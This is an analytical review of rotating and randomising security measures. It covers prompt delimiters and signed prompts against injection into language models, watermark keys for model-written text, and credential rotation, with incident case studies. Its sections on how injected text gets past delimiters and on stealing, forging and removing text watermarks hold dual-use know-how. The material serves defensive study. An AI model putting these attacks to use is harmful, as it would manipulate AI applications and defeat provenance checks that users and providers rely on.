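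Most other recent evidence comes from designers testing their own defences. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) combines decisions from a pool of models and periodically replaces the pool. *HybridMTD* takes a majority vote from a random subset of models chosen for each input. *MorphStrata* (2026) adapts Morphence to data recorded over time. These studies extend model switching to new settings but don't address the objections raised by Dbouk and Shanbhag or by Rashid and Such.

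*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published in October 2026, describes a defence against attackers who can see a model's scores. Instead of adding random noise, the defence misleads attackers with a distortion that always points the same way, which they can't remove by averaging repeated answers. The paper reports that the defence held up against EOT and another adaptive attack, but acknowledges that the results don't prove the consistent distortion is why it worked.

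Readers have good reason to wait for outside tests before relying on any of these newer results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences for language models. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and spent much more effort on them, which raised the success rate above 90% for most of the 12.

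## Changing prompts, delimiters and settings in language models

Retraining a classifier takes minutes or hours, but an application built on a language model can assemble a different prompt for every request in a few milliseconds or less. Each of an attacker's queries can therefore face a different target. This only helps if the attack relies on the part of the prompt that changes.

### Random markers around untrusted text

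A language model receives its input as one stream of text, including the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any web page or email the application has fetched. Developers often put markers, called delimiters or separators, around the untrusted text and tell the model not to follow instructions between them.

Suppose a cookery site uses a model to summarise recipes that readers send in, and its prompt says that each recipe lies between the words START and END. A reader who knows these markers can send a hamburger recipe, write END partway through, and add a request for a salad recipe, which then seems to come from the site. If the site instead chooses a random marker for each recipe, such as END-7f3a, the reader's END doesn't close the recipe, and the request stays inside the markers.

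The reader could instead write, as part of the recipe, that nobody should serve this hamburger without its salad and that a good summary will explain how to make one. This text isn't disguised as a message from the site. The markers show where the recipe begins and ends, but the model may still do what the recipe suggests. Using a longer marker or changing it more often would not prevent this.

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) tested three ways of marking untrusted text. Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the text. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, for example by replacing every space with ^. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which capable models can read. The team generated 1,000 documents that told the model to reply with a single keyword, and counted an attack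 as successful only if the model abandoned its task to do so.

When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised these documents without a defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiting roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, although GPT-4 still performed well with it.

Hines and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers have seen the whole system prompt, and suggest generating a new marker before each request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. Five characters from a set of 30 would give about 24 million possibilities. They also suggest inserting markers at random positions, because text without spaces would otherwise contain none. They don't report any tests of random markers or positions.

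The protection may have little to do with secrecy. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for Google's Gemini that inserts markers into emails every eight characters. It worked mainly by disrupting tokenisation, which divides text into the units a model processes, often whole words. A marker in the middle of a word breaks it into less familiar pieces, which makes the model less likely to treat the text as an instruction. A publicly known marker should do this as well as a secret one.

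### Choosing markers from a pool

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, did build and test a randomised scheme, polymorphic prompt assembling (PPA). For each request, PPA picks a pair of markers at random from a list of n pairs, puts them around the user's text, and names them in the system prompt. The attacker may know the whole list but not the current choice. If the attacker includes a guess in the text, the chance of success is

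P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p

where p is the average chance that the attack works despite a wrong guess. The formula assumes that a right guess always works.

PPA uses 84 pairs, and p is at most 5% on average, so P is at most about 6.1%. Guessing accounts for only 1.2 percentage points of that. With a million pairs, P could still be about 5%, because adding pairs doesn't stop text that succeeds without the right marker.

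Wang and colleagues therefore also tried to reduce p. They tested 100 markers against strong attacks, kept the best 20, and had a language model vary them over several rounds. Emoji markers never got p below 10%. The best markers were long, used ordinary keyboard characters, and included words such as BEGIN, and a fixed marker could have the same advantages.

The wording of the system prompt mattered even more. When five system prompts explained the same list of markers to GPT-3.5 in different ways, attack success rates ranged from 21% to 95%.

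For the main test, Wang and colleagues used the best wording and markers. They ran 1,200 attack texts of 12 types five times each against four models. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against GPT-3.5, 1.9% against GPT-4, 4.3% against DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% against Llama 3.3 70B. These results are hard to interpret because the comparison has no undefended model and no version with one good, fixed marker. Without the fixed-marker version, the results can't show how much the random choice contributed. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

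### A new marker for every request

If a model reveals a marker from PPA's pool, that marker remains in use for later requests. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the pool with a new pair of markers for each request, so a leaked marker is useless for the next one. (Liu also worked on the original PPA.) The program combines the time, a session number and 16 random bytes, hashes them, and uses 96 bits of the result in each marker.

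By Wang and colleagues' formula, this should lower the success rate by only about one percentage point, the part due to guessing. Leaks shouldn't add much to that, since the pool is public and an attacker can read all 84 pairs in the project's code. Yet Dorzhiev and Liu measured a much larger improvement on one model. They ran each of these attacks 100 times:

| Model | Attack | Success with the pool | Success with new markers |
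|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | M1 | 88% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | M2 | 9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | M1 | 45% | 38% |

Unpredictability is a poor explanation for the 50-point fall on Llama. The attack text was the same every time and no marker leaked in any of these runs, so the attacker never used knowledge of an earlier marker. The new markers may have been better, since all were long and contained the word BEGIN or END. Dorzhiev and Liu could have checked this by using one of the new markers for all 100 runs. If the success rate had stayed near 38%, changing the marker would have contributed nothing. They don't report this test, and the difference on DeepSeek isn't statistically significant.

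They ran 14 other texts 30 times each. They put the margin of error for 30 runs at about 9 percentage points, but their own formula gives about 17 points. A fall from 40% to 20% for one attack could therefore easily be chance, though a fall from 87% to 13% for another is too large to be.

Dorzhiev and Liu's 87% comes from a single text. Wang and colleagues had reported a success rate of only 1.6% for the same type of attack on the same model, averaged over at least 100 different texts. An average can be very low even if one text nearly always works, and an attacker would use that text.

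New markers don't always prevent leaks. One attack made the model reveal its marker in 47% of runs when markers came from the pool and in none when they were new, but another attack succeeded in every run with either method. A leaked new marker is still useful to an attacker for less time than one from the pool.

A new marker adds little delay, though Dorzhiev and Liu report the amount inconsistently. They say it adds 2.7 microseconds to each request, but their average times of 1.4 and 4.1 milliseconds differ by 2.7 milliseconds, a thousand times as long. Either delay is minor if the model takes half a second to answer.

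### Signed prompts

*Prompt Fencing* (2025) proposes digital signatures instead of secret markers. The scheme works as follows:

1. The application divides the prompt into segments and labels each one with its type, its source, the time, and how far the model should trust it.
2. It signs each segment and its label with a private key.
3. A gateway, which is an ordinary program in front of the model, checks the signatures. If one is invalid, it rejects the prompt.
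4. The model receives the labelled segments and is supposed to treat each one according to its label.

An attacker may know the format of the labels and how the gateway checks them, but can't forge a signature without the private key. If the reader of the cookery site adds a false label that presents the salad request as a trusted instruction, the gateway will reject the label. The gateway checks the signature by calculation, so the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

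The gateway does, however, let through the recipe that recommends a salad, because the site correctly labels it as an untrusted recipe and signs it. The label is then just more text in the model's input, and the developer has to train or prompt the model to treat the recipe as untrusted. The developer can replace a stolen signing key, as with an API key, but this won't change how the model responds to a correctly labelled recipe.

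The signature also doesn't protect against mistakes by the application. If the site copies the reader's name into its own instructions before signing them, it signs anything the reader has hidden in the name too.

Developers have trained models to keep instructions and data apart, but Nasr and colleagues found that determined attackers could still defeat this training. They tested two such systems, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, but not Prompt Fencing. Their attack on StruQ succeeded in every case they tried. Against MetaSecAlign, they succeeded 96% of the time, compared with the 2% its developers had reported for a fixed set of attacks.

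Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones along the same line as callers' voices. Some callers imitated the tones to make free calls, and telephone companies later fixed this by sending control signals on a separate channel. Current language models have no comparable channel.

A developer can get some of the same benefit by having the system plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because most of the attacks would certainly have failed. They note that such designs suit only some tasks and make the system noticeably less useful.

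### Changing the model, its instructions or its sampling

A service could also vary which model answers, the wording of the system prompt, or the sampling settings. An attacker then has to find text that works under enough of these variations, rather than discover a secret.

Most services already generate text with some randomness. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the service draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal one time and an answer the next.

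This gives an attacker a new chance with each attempt. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. An average of 2% could also mean that one text in 50 always works and the rest never do, in which case an attacker who tries 100 different texts has the same 87% chance. Hines and colleagues found that temperature had no notable effect on how often injections succeeded, so adjusting it is unlikely to offer much protection.

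An attacker who hides an injection in a web page doesn't have to repeat it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned source can compromise every user whose application retrieves it. If 10,000 assistants read the page and each has an independent 2% chance of obeying it, about 200 will. As with random switching between classifiers, variation between assistants makes it unlikely that all or none of them obey, but doesn't change the average number that do.

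Varying the system prompt can make attacks more likely to succeed if some versions are weak. PPA's published algorithm can choose the wording at random, as well as the markers. Across the five wordings that Wang and colleagues compared, the attack success rate averaged about 47%, against 21% for the best one, so choosing evenly among them would have been much worse than always using the best. As with pools of classifiers, random choice helps only if the options are about equally good and fail on different inputs.

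The same applies to changing models. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 100% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and in 75% against GPT-5 Mini, with no added defence. Suppose a service picked one of these three models at random for each request. If an attack text that worked on one model never worked on the others, the attacker would succeed at most a third of the time. If the same text worked on every model the search could beat in that case, the rate could be as high as 92%, and the service would do better to use GPT-5 Mini alone. Nasr and colleagues made a separate text for each model and case, so their results don't show how often a text that works on one model also works on another.

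Other evidence is mixed. Brodt and colleagues cite work from 2023 that found jailbreak texts effective across several models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how ten small open models responded to attacks. It also tested five simple defences, one of which generated several answers and compared them to choose the safest. All five helped against straightforward attacks, but long, elaborate prompts consistently got past them.

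Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) classify 34 jailbreaking methods in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). About ten need no feedback from the target, so the attacker takes no measurements that changing settings between queries could spoil. The others use the target's responses to improve a prompt, and random variation could slow them down, at least until the attacker averages over it.

Xu and colleagues sort defences into five types by where they act, such as filters on the input or changes to the model's training. None of the types is defined by change over time. They tested 13 attacks and five defences, and argue that studies rely too heavily on the attack success rate. They also want to know how consistently an attack works from one run to the next, which the repeat evasion rate measures for a single input.

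### Tests by adaptive attackers

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked fall into four groups: special prompts, extra training, filters, and schemes that hide a secret from the attacker. The researchers used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and human contestants, and chose the attacks that seemed most suitable for each defence. The search could send up to 800 queries per case, and the reinforcement learning attack ran for 32 sessions of five attempts per case. The contest had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

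Spotlighting was among the 12. The table compares a fixed attack with the automated search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent uses tools such as email.

| Model | Fixed attack, no defence | Fixed attack, spotlighting | Search, no defence | Search, spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
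| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |

On Gemini, the search typically needed 14 queries to succeed against spotlighting and 13 against the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. The GPT-5 Mini result looks like an exception, but they note that the search varied a lot between runs and expect a larger budget to raise its success rate. In the human contest, entries succeeded more often with spotlighting than without it on four of six models, though the contestants varied widely in skill and effort.

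Nasr and colleagues don't say whether their markers were random. They also didn't test PPA, or any scheme that varies the model or its settings for each request, so the table is not direct evidence against those designs. But the successful attack texts they published for spotlighting present the attacker's instruction as a normal part of the task, much as the recipe recommends a salad. They don't imitate a marker, so there is no obvious reason why a random one would have stopped them.

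Two of the 12 defences relied on something hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails, the system flags the text. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case, using texts that redirected the main model but still let the first model repeat the key. Choosing a new key for every request would probably not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to know it.

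The other, MELON, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a hidden one the second time. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags a possible injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defence, and in 95% when Nasr and colleagues gave it full details of the design. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still worked. Rewording the hidden request each time would help only if the attacker needed its exact wording, and knowing what kind of request it was seems to have been enough.

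Human attackers did even better than the search. In 29 cases where both faced the same model, defence and task, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human contestant succeeded in each case.

### Whether old attacks survive model updates

Few companies are known to rotate models as a defence, but providers regularly replace their models with new versions. Brodt and colleagues say that a particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, while the underlying vulnerability persists. This is plausible, but they don't provide measurements to support it.

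Nasr and colleagues' results offer an indirect test, because MetaSecAlign 70B is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the fixed attack | 35% | 5% |
| Success of a new search | 100% | 96% |
| Typical queries needed by a successful search | 14 | 37 |

Retraining stopped the old attack in most of the cases where it had worked, but a new search succeeded nearly as often as before. The attacker typically needed 23 more queries. An ordinary update might achieve less, since MetaSecAlign's developers trained it specifically to resist injections. The fixed attack, from a benchmark published in 2024, still worked 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025.

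These figures suggest that updates help against people who copy published attacks, but much less against those who can search for new ones. A provider that releases a model every few months can't interrupt a search that takes a few dozen queries. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to attack.

An update also has to reach the system under attack. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that when users download an open model and run it themselves, nobody can patch all the copies centrally. An old attack will keep working on each copy until the owner replaces that copy.

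Injected text that an assistant has saved can also outlast an update. Brodt and colleagues describe injections that persist in an assistant's memory or in the documents it searches. If the application treats its memory as trusted, it will put the saved text outside the new markers or sign it as its own. The developer then has to find and delete the text, much as a company has to remove an intruder from a server before issuing new credentials.

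## Rotating the keys of text watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise text its language model wrote. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) report in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark their models' text. Anthropic says it does this to comply with the EU AI Act (*How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026).

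A text watermark depends on a secret key that alters how the model chooses words. An old watermark key is harder to retire than an API key, because text watermarked with it stays in circulation and the provider can recognise that text only by continuing to test for the old key.

### How the key marks a text

The best-known design comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. It works as follows:

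1. Before the model chooses each token (a word or part of one), a program combines the secret key with the preceding token or tokens and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green list", which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red list" of the rest.
3. The program adds a small amount δ to the model's score for every green token. The model then picks a token as usual.
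4. To check a text, a detector with the key rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

If two tokens are equally likely, only one is green, and δ is 2, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. If only one token makes sense, the model will nearly always use it, whatever its colour. According to Android Authority, Anthropic says its own watermark is weaker in factual passages.

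Human writing has green tokens too, so the detector has to decide whether there are more than chance would explain. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the usual test for a text of T tokens, g of them green:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is one half and a text has 200 tokens. If a human wrote it, about 100 tokens would be green, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If 130 are green, z is 30/7.07 = 4.24. A detector with a threshold of 3.09, which wrongly flags about 0.1% of human texts, would flag this one.

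Google's SynthID-Text uses the key to decide which token the model draws and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The detector still checks whether the tokens the key favours appear more often than chance. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026), Claude uses a version of this design.

### Learning the green lists

An attacker may want to forge the mark, so that harmful text seems to come from the provider's model, or to remove it, so that generated text passes as human. With a fixed key, both are possible without finding the key itself. (The attackers of the KIDS detector did recover its key.)

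Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated the attack. The attacker collects many responses, counts how often each token follows particular earlier tokens, and compares the counts with those from an unwatermarked model. If "rapid" follows "very" three times as often in the watermarked text, it is probably green after "very". The attacker can then forge the watermark by making another model favour the tokens that seem green, or remove it by making a paraphrasing model avoid them.

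Both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and the queries cost less than $50 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. One target was SelfHash, a version of the green-list watermark that researchers had thought safe. Paraphrasing alone almost never removed its mark from long texts, but paraphrasing with the stolen information did so over 80% of the time. SelfHash uses four tokens, but its list depends only on the current token and whichever of the four has the smallest hash value, so the same combinations recur often enough for an attacker to count them.

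Attackers now have other methods. *TANGO* (2026) describes an optimisation technique that recovers the green list of a single-key design, and *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) proposes a stealing method that adapts as it generates text.

Rotation could limit how many responses an attacker gets under each key. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) measured how often attackers with different numbers of responses could forge harmful text carrying the SelfHash watermark. With 100 responses, the attack succeeded at most 9% of the time. With 10,000, it succeeded 79% of the time if the attacker had the provider's model and 63% if they had only a weaker one.

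An attacker who collects one response a second can gather 10,000 in less than three hours, so daily rotation wouldn't stop the attack. Limiting this attacker to 100 responses per key would require 864 keys a day. An attacker who has learned yesterday's green lists can also keep using them as long as the detector accepts yesterday's key.

### What each extra key costs the detector

Every key the detector tries gives a human-written text another chance of matching by accident. If each test has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the tests are independent, 100 keys give an overall rate of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The detector would flag about 95 out of 1,000 essays by students who had never used the model.

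The provider can compensate by making each test stricter. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.1% with 100 keys, each test's rate must be only about 0.001%, which raises the threshold from 3.09 to about 4.26. The text with 130 green tokens out of 200 would now narrowly go undetected.

A stricter threshold requires a longer text. For a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so the length needed grows with the square of the threshold. The last column below shows the length needed when 65% of the tokens are green.

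| Keys to test | Overall false positives at 0.1% per key | Threshold that keeps the total at 0.1% | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 106 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.48 | 135 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.26 | 202 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 5.20 | 300 |

With 100 keys, or about three months of daily rotation, the detector needs about 1.9 times as much text as with one key. The amount of text needed rises slowly after that, so a provider can use many keys and still recognise long documents, but a provider that rotates often will lose the ability to recognise short documents.

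A reliable timestamp would remove this drawback. If the provider knew that the model had written a text on 3 March, it could test only that day's key, with a threshold of 3.09. An attacker with last month's green lists also couldn't pass off a forgery as today's text. But a publication date shows only that a text existed by then. A student can hand in an essay in May that the model wrote in March, so the provider would have to test all the earlier keys or risk missing it.

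### Choosing a key at random for each response

A provider can keep a small pool of keys and draw one for each response instead of changing keys on a schedule. The attacker's samples then contain a mixture of marks, and the number of keys to test for detection doesn't grow with time. Some designs need varied keys for another reason. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that certain watermarks can reduce the variety of a model's answers unless the provider manages key rotation carefully.

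Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, tested a pool of keys against Jovanović and colleagues' forgery method. The attacker collected 2.2 million tokens, and the detection threshold kept false positives below 0.1%. Forgery succeeded 91% of the time with one key, 13% with three, and almost never with more than seven.

Aremu and colleagues added a rule that a text is genuine only if it matches exactly one key. An attacker who learns from mixed samples tends to favour tokens from several keys' green lists at once. If they push harder to match one key, they are likely to match others too. The table shows how often harmful forgeries passed when the provider's model was Llama 13B with SelfHash:

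| Keys in the pool | Accept a match with any key | Accept only a match with exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% |

The middle column shows that, without the new rule, mixing the samples achieves much less than Pang and colleagues found. Aremu and colleagues used a looser overall false-positive rate of 1%, a strong watermark and responses of 800 tokens, all of which could help a weak forgery pass.

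The new rule also makes some failed forgeries easy to spot, because a single response should not match more than one key. With four keys, the gap between the columns implies that about 30% of forgery attempts matched two or more keys. At that rate, an attacker who published ten forgeries would have a 97% chance of producing at least one that matched multiple keys.

Honest users can trigger the same alarm by pasting together parts of several responses, so Aremu and colleagues recommend a review instead of an automatic accusation. With four keys, the detector also missed 3% of genuine text, compared with none for a single key. The miss rate would probably be higher for texts much shorter than 800 tokens, because the stricter threshold for four keys requires nearly 50% more text.

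They also give a theoretical limit on the attacker's success. If a forgery matches each of r keys independently with the same probability p, the chance of matching exactly one is rp(1 − p)ʳ⁻¹. This is highest when p = 1/r, which gives 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and falls towards about 37% as keys are added. Collecting more samples doesn't raise the limit, provided the matches are independent and equally likely. In tests with Mistral-7B and two keys, forgery succeeded 53% of the time against SelfHash and 56% against Unigram, a design that uses one fixed green list per key. Both exceed the 50% limit, which suggests that the assumptions don't quite hold.

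### Sorting the samples by key

The limit also doesn't apply if the attacker can work out which responses share a key. Aremu and colleagues gave the attacker some responses labelled by key, to train a program that sorted the rest. With 5,000 labelled responses for each of four keys, the program was right 92% of the time, and forgery succeeded 65% of the time. Without sorting, forgery succeeded 26% of the time for the same watermark on Mistral-7B.

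They describe labels as a worst case that shouldn't arise in practice. But under scheduled rotation, the attacker can label responses by when they were generated. If the key changes at midnight, every response from the same day has the same key. Even if the schedule is secret, responses collected within a few minutes of each other will usually share a key.

Random selection hides the labels, but the attacker can group responses by which words are unusually common in them. With 5,000 responses per key, forgery succeeded up to 62% of the time against Unigram and 45% against SelfHash. The attack on SelfHash almost always failed if the attacker didn't know the watermark's design. A provider that follows Kerckhoffs's principle assumes the attacker does know the design, so it has to plan for the higher success rates.

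### Removing the mark

Drawing a new key for each response gives attackers a way to get unmarked text. In Pang and colleagues' attack, the attacker sends the same unfinished text many times, counts which token comes next, picks one in proportion to those counts, and repeats this for the following token. If two tokens are equally likely without a watermark, the first might appear 88% of the time under one key and 12% under another, which averages to the original 50%. The same kind of averaging defeats many randomised classifiers.

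A small pool of keys can leave an average bias, as Desyatirikov notes. With three keys and half the vocabulary green under each, one token in eight is green under all three, so the average still favours it. In Pang and colleagues' tests, attackers removed the watermark 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with more than seven, the same pool size that nearly eliminated forgery.

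The attack needs many queries for each token. At ten per token, a 200-token text would take 2,000 queries, and Pang and colleagues recommend limiting how fast users can send them. Scheduled rotation makes averaging harder, because an attacker would have to repeat each query over several days to see several keys. But it also helps a forger tell which samples share a key, so the provider has to choose which attack to make easier.

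How often paraphrasing removes a watermark doesn't depend on the number of keys. Aremu and colleagues found that a standard paraphraser removed the SelfHash watermark in 1% to 3% of cases, whether the pool had one key or four. A stronger version, which uses Jovanović and colleagues' stealing method, removed it in 88% to 90% of cases.

A forger can also edit a genuine response, which requires no knowledge of the key. Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make each watermarked sentence false by changing fewer than three words. About 94% of the edited texts kept a z-score above 4. In one example, Alan Turing's year of birth changed from 1912 to 1950, and the text still carried the watermark. Changing the key can't prevent this, because most of the text came from the provider's model.

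### Changing the list within a text

Even with a fixed key, the green list can change at every token. If it depends on the previous four tokens, an attacker will seldom see the same four often enough to learn the list. But a paraphraser who replaces one token changes the lists that the detector rebuilds for the next four positions.

Carmona and colleagues compared designs on two small models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B. They set every detector to a 5% false-positive rate, so a forgery rate near 5% is no better than chance. "Signal lost" is the proportion by which the most damaging edit reduced the detector's ability to distinguish watermarked from ordinary text.

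| Design | What the list or choice depends on | Forgeries accepted | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | The key alone | 100% | 15–18% |
| KGW-1 | The previous token | 90–94% | 37–41% |
| KGW-4 | Several previous tokens | 5–7% | 80–93% |
| SynthID | Several previous tokens | 6–9% | 66–68% |
| KeyedLex | The previous sentence's grammar | 33–56% | 53–60% |

Carmona and colleagues' own proposal, KeyedLex, has a pool of four secret lists and uses the mix of nouns, verbs and other word types in one sentence to choose the list for the next. Its detector tries all four, so an edit that points to the wrong list doesn't necessarily hide the watermark. Rewording a sentence changes its grammar less often than its words, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach all the lists and average over them. With only two lists, forgers who favoured tokens at random passed 56% of the time. Increasing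 the number from four to 16 reduced detection of the model's own text from 92% to 85%.

Rotation would give a design like SynthID little extra protection against the forgery methods in these tests, which included Jovanović and colleagues' attack with thousands of samples. The design's weakness is paraphrasing, which rotation doesn't address. However, Carmona and colleagues tested the released version of SynthID, and the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many preceding tokens its watermark uses or whether its keys change. Desyatirikov ran ten configurations of a published watermark test on a Claude model that Anthropic says it watermarks, and none detected a watermark.

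## Operating costs and ways rotation fails

Changing a key can lock out customers or leave a stolen key working, even when the change is well timed. Engineers have made both mistakes with access keys, and several of the companies involved have explained what went wrong. Changing a model takes more work than changing a key because the operator also has to test whether the new model performs well.

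### Changing a key without interrupting the service

Suppose a customer of the malware-detection service has 200 programs that use the same API key. A safe change has six steps:

1. Make an inventory of every copy of the key and every program that uses it. A program missing from the list will stop working when the old key does. A key missing from the list won't change at all.
2. Issue the new key. It has to be random, and it has to reach the programs by a route the thief can't read.
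3. Accept both keys for a while. If the server switches instantly, each program fails until someone updates it. If the updates are spread evenly over a day, the average program is down for 12 hours.
4. Move the programs to the new key, then check the server's logs to see whether anything still uses the old one.
5. Revoke the old key. Until then, a thief who has it has lost nothing.
6. Verify the result by sending one request with each key. The server should refuse the old key and accept the new one. The operator should also look for any accounts the thief created while the old key worked, because revoking the key won't remove them.

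A recent series of attacks may illustrate a failure at step 2. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes how refrigeration units in hundreds of French supermarkets went into defrost mode. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, pointed out that many such units connect directly to the internet, with the username "admin" and a password that changes daily. Changing the password doesn't keep out anyone who can work out the new one each day.

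Rotating signing keys requires more careful timing, because other companies' programs check the signatures. These programs usually save a copy of the issuer's list of public keys. If they refresh it every 24 hours, the issuer should publish a new public key at least 24 hours before signing anything with it, or some programs will reject valid tokens. If each signed token lasts an hour, the issuer should keep the old public key on the list for at least an hour after signing the last token with the old key.

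The saved copies also delay revocation, because some programs will accept tokens forged with a stolen private key for up to 24 hours after the issuer removes the key from its list.

### A signing key removed while still in use

Azure Active Directory handled logins for Microsoft's services and many other companies' applications. In March 2021, it used an automated system to remove unused signing keys on a schedule. Microsoft had marked one key "retain" because a migration between clouds still needed it. According to Microsoft's preliminary account, a bug made the system ignore the mark and remove the key.

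The public list of keys changed at 19:00 UTC on 15 March. According to Microsoft, quoted in The Stack, applications picked up the new list and stopped trusting tokens signed with a key missing from it, so people could not use those applications.

Microsoft restored the old list just over two hours later, according to iTnews' *Wrongly removed key caused Azure Active Directory outage*, but some services took much longer to recover. HackersOnlineClub's *Azure AD Suffers Outage After Microsoft Mistakenly Removed Digital Keys* reproduces a timeline in which Microsoft declared the incident over at 09:25 UTC the next day, more than 14 hours after it began. Snowflake, a data company whose customers could log in through Active Directory, recorded about 15.5 hours of trouble in its *Multiple AZURE Regions* (2021).

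Microsoft's inventory listed this key correctly, but the software that removed it didn't act on the inventory. Checking whether the key was still in use, as in step 4, would probably have caught the mistake, because applications were still receiving tokens signed with it. An operator can also withdraw a key from a small part of the system first and wait to see whether anything breaks.

### An old key that still worked

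A key left in use too long causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 used a Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read other people's email. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* links the group to China and counts 22 organisations and over 500 individuals as victims, including the US commerce secretary.

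Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), as quoted by Duo, unforeseen difficulties in hardening the systems for consumer keys delayed its retirement.

Microsoft rotated these keys infrequently and by hand. It stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. This may not have been the March outage, which Microsoft blamed on automation. BTW Media adds that Microsoft had planned to move the consumer keys to the automated system it used for business accounts but hadn't finished, and that no alert warned the responsible teams about old keys.

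A company may stop rotating keys because a failed rotation can cause an immediate, obvious outage, while an old key may never cause any harm. But postponing a rotation tends to make the next one riskier, and so more tempting to postpone, because more programs come to depend on the old key and fewer employees remember how to replace it.

If Microsoft had retired the key on time, Storm-0558 would have needed to steal a newer one. It might have managed that, since Microsoft still couldn't show how the group had obtained the first. The attack also relied on a flaw that rotation wouldn't have fixed. Microsoft's business email accepted tokens signed with the key, which should only have worked for consumer accounts, so a stolen consumer key issued the day before would have opened the same mailboxes.

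### Four credentials out of thousands

In October 2023, an intruder broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network. Cloudflare tried to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas admit in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that it missed one access token and three service accounts (accounts used by programs) "out of thousands", because it wrongly believed they were unused.

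The intruder began probing Cloudflare's systems on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta break-in, and got into its internal wiki and bug database the next day. On 16 November, they used one of the missed accounts to create another that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep their access if Cloudflare closed the first. They also read tickets about how Cloudflare rotated secrets and had responded to the Okta incident.

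An automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team on 23 November. The team disabled the stolen service account 35 minutes later, but took another 48 minutes to find and disable an account the intruder had created. It didn't remove the remote-control software the intruder had installed until the following day.

Cloudflare then replaced all of its more than 5,000 production credentials, and reimaged and rebooted every machine in its global network. Much of its technical staff worked on the clean-up from 27 November to 5 January. The company says the intruder didn't reach customer data or the global network, largely because other controls, such as hardware security keys, blocked them.

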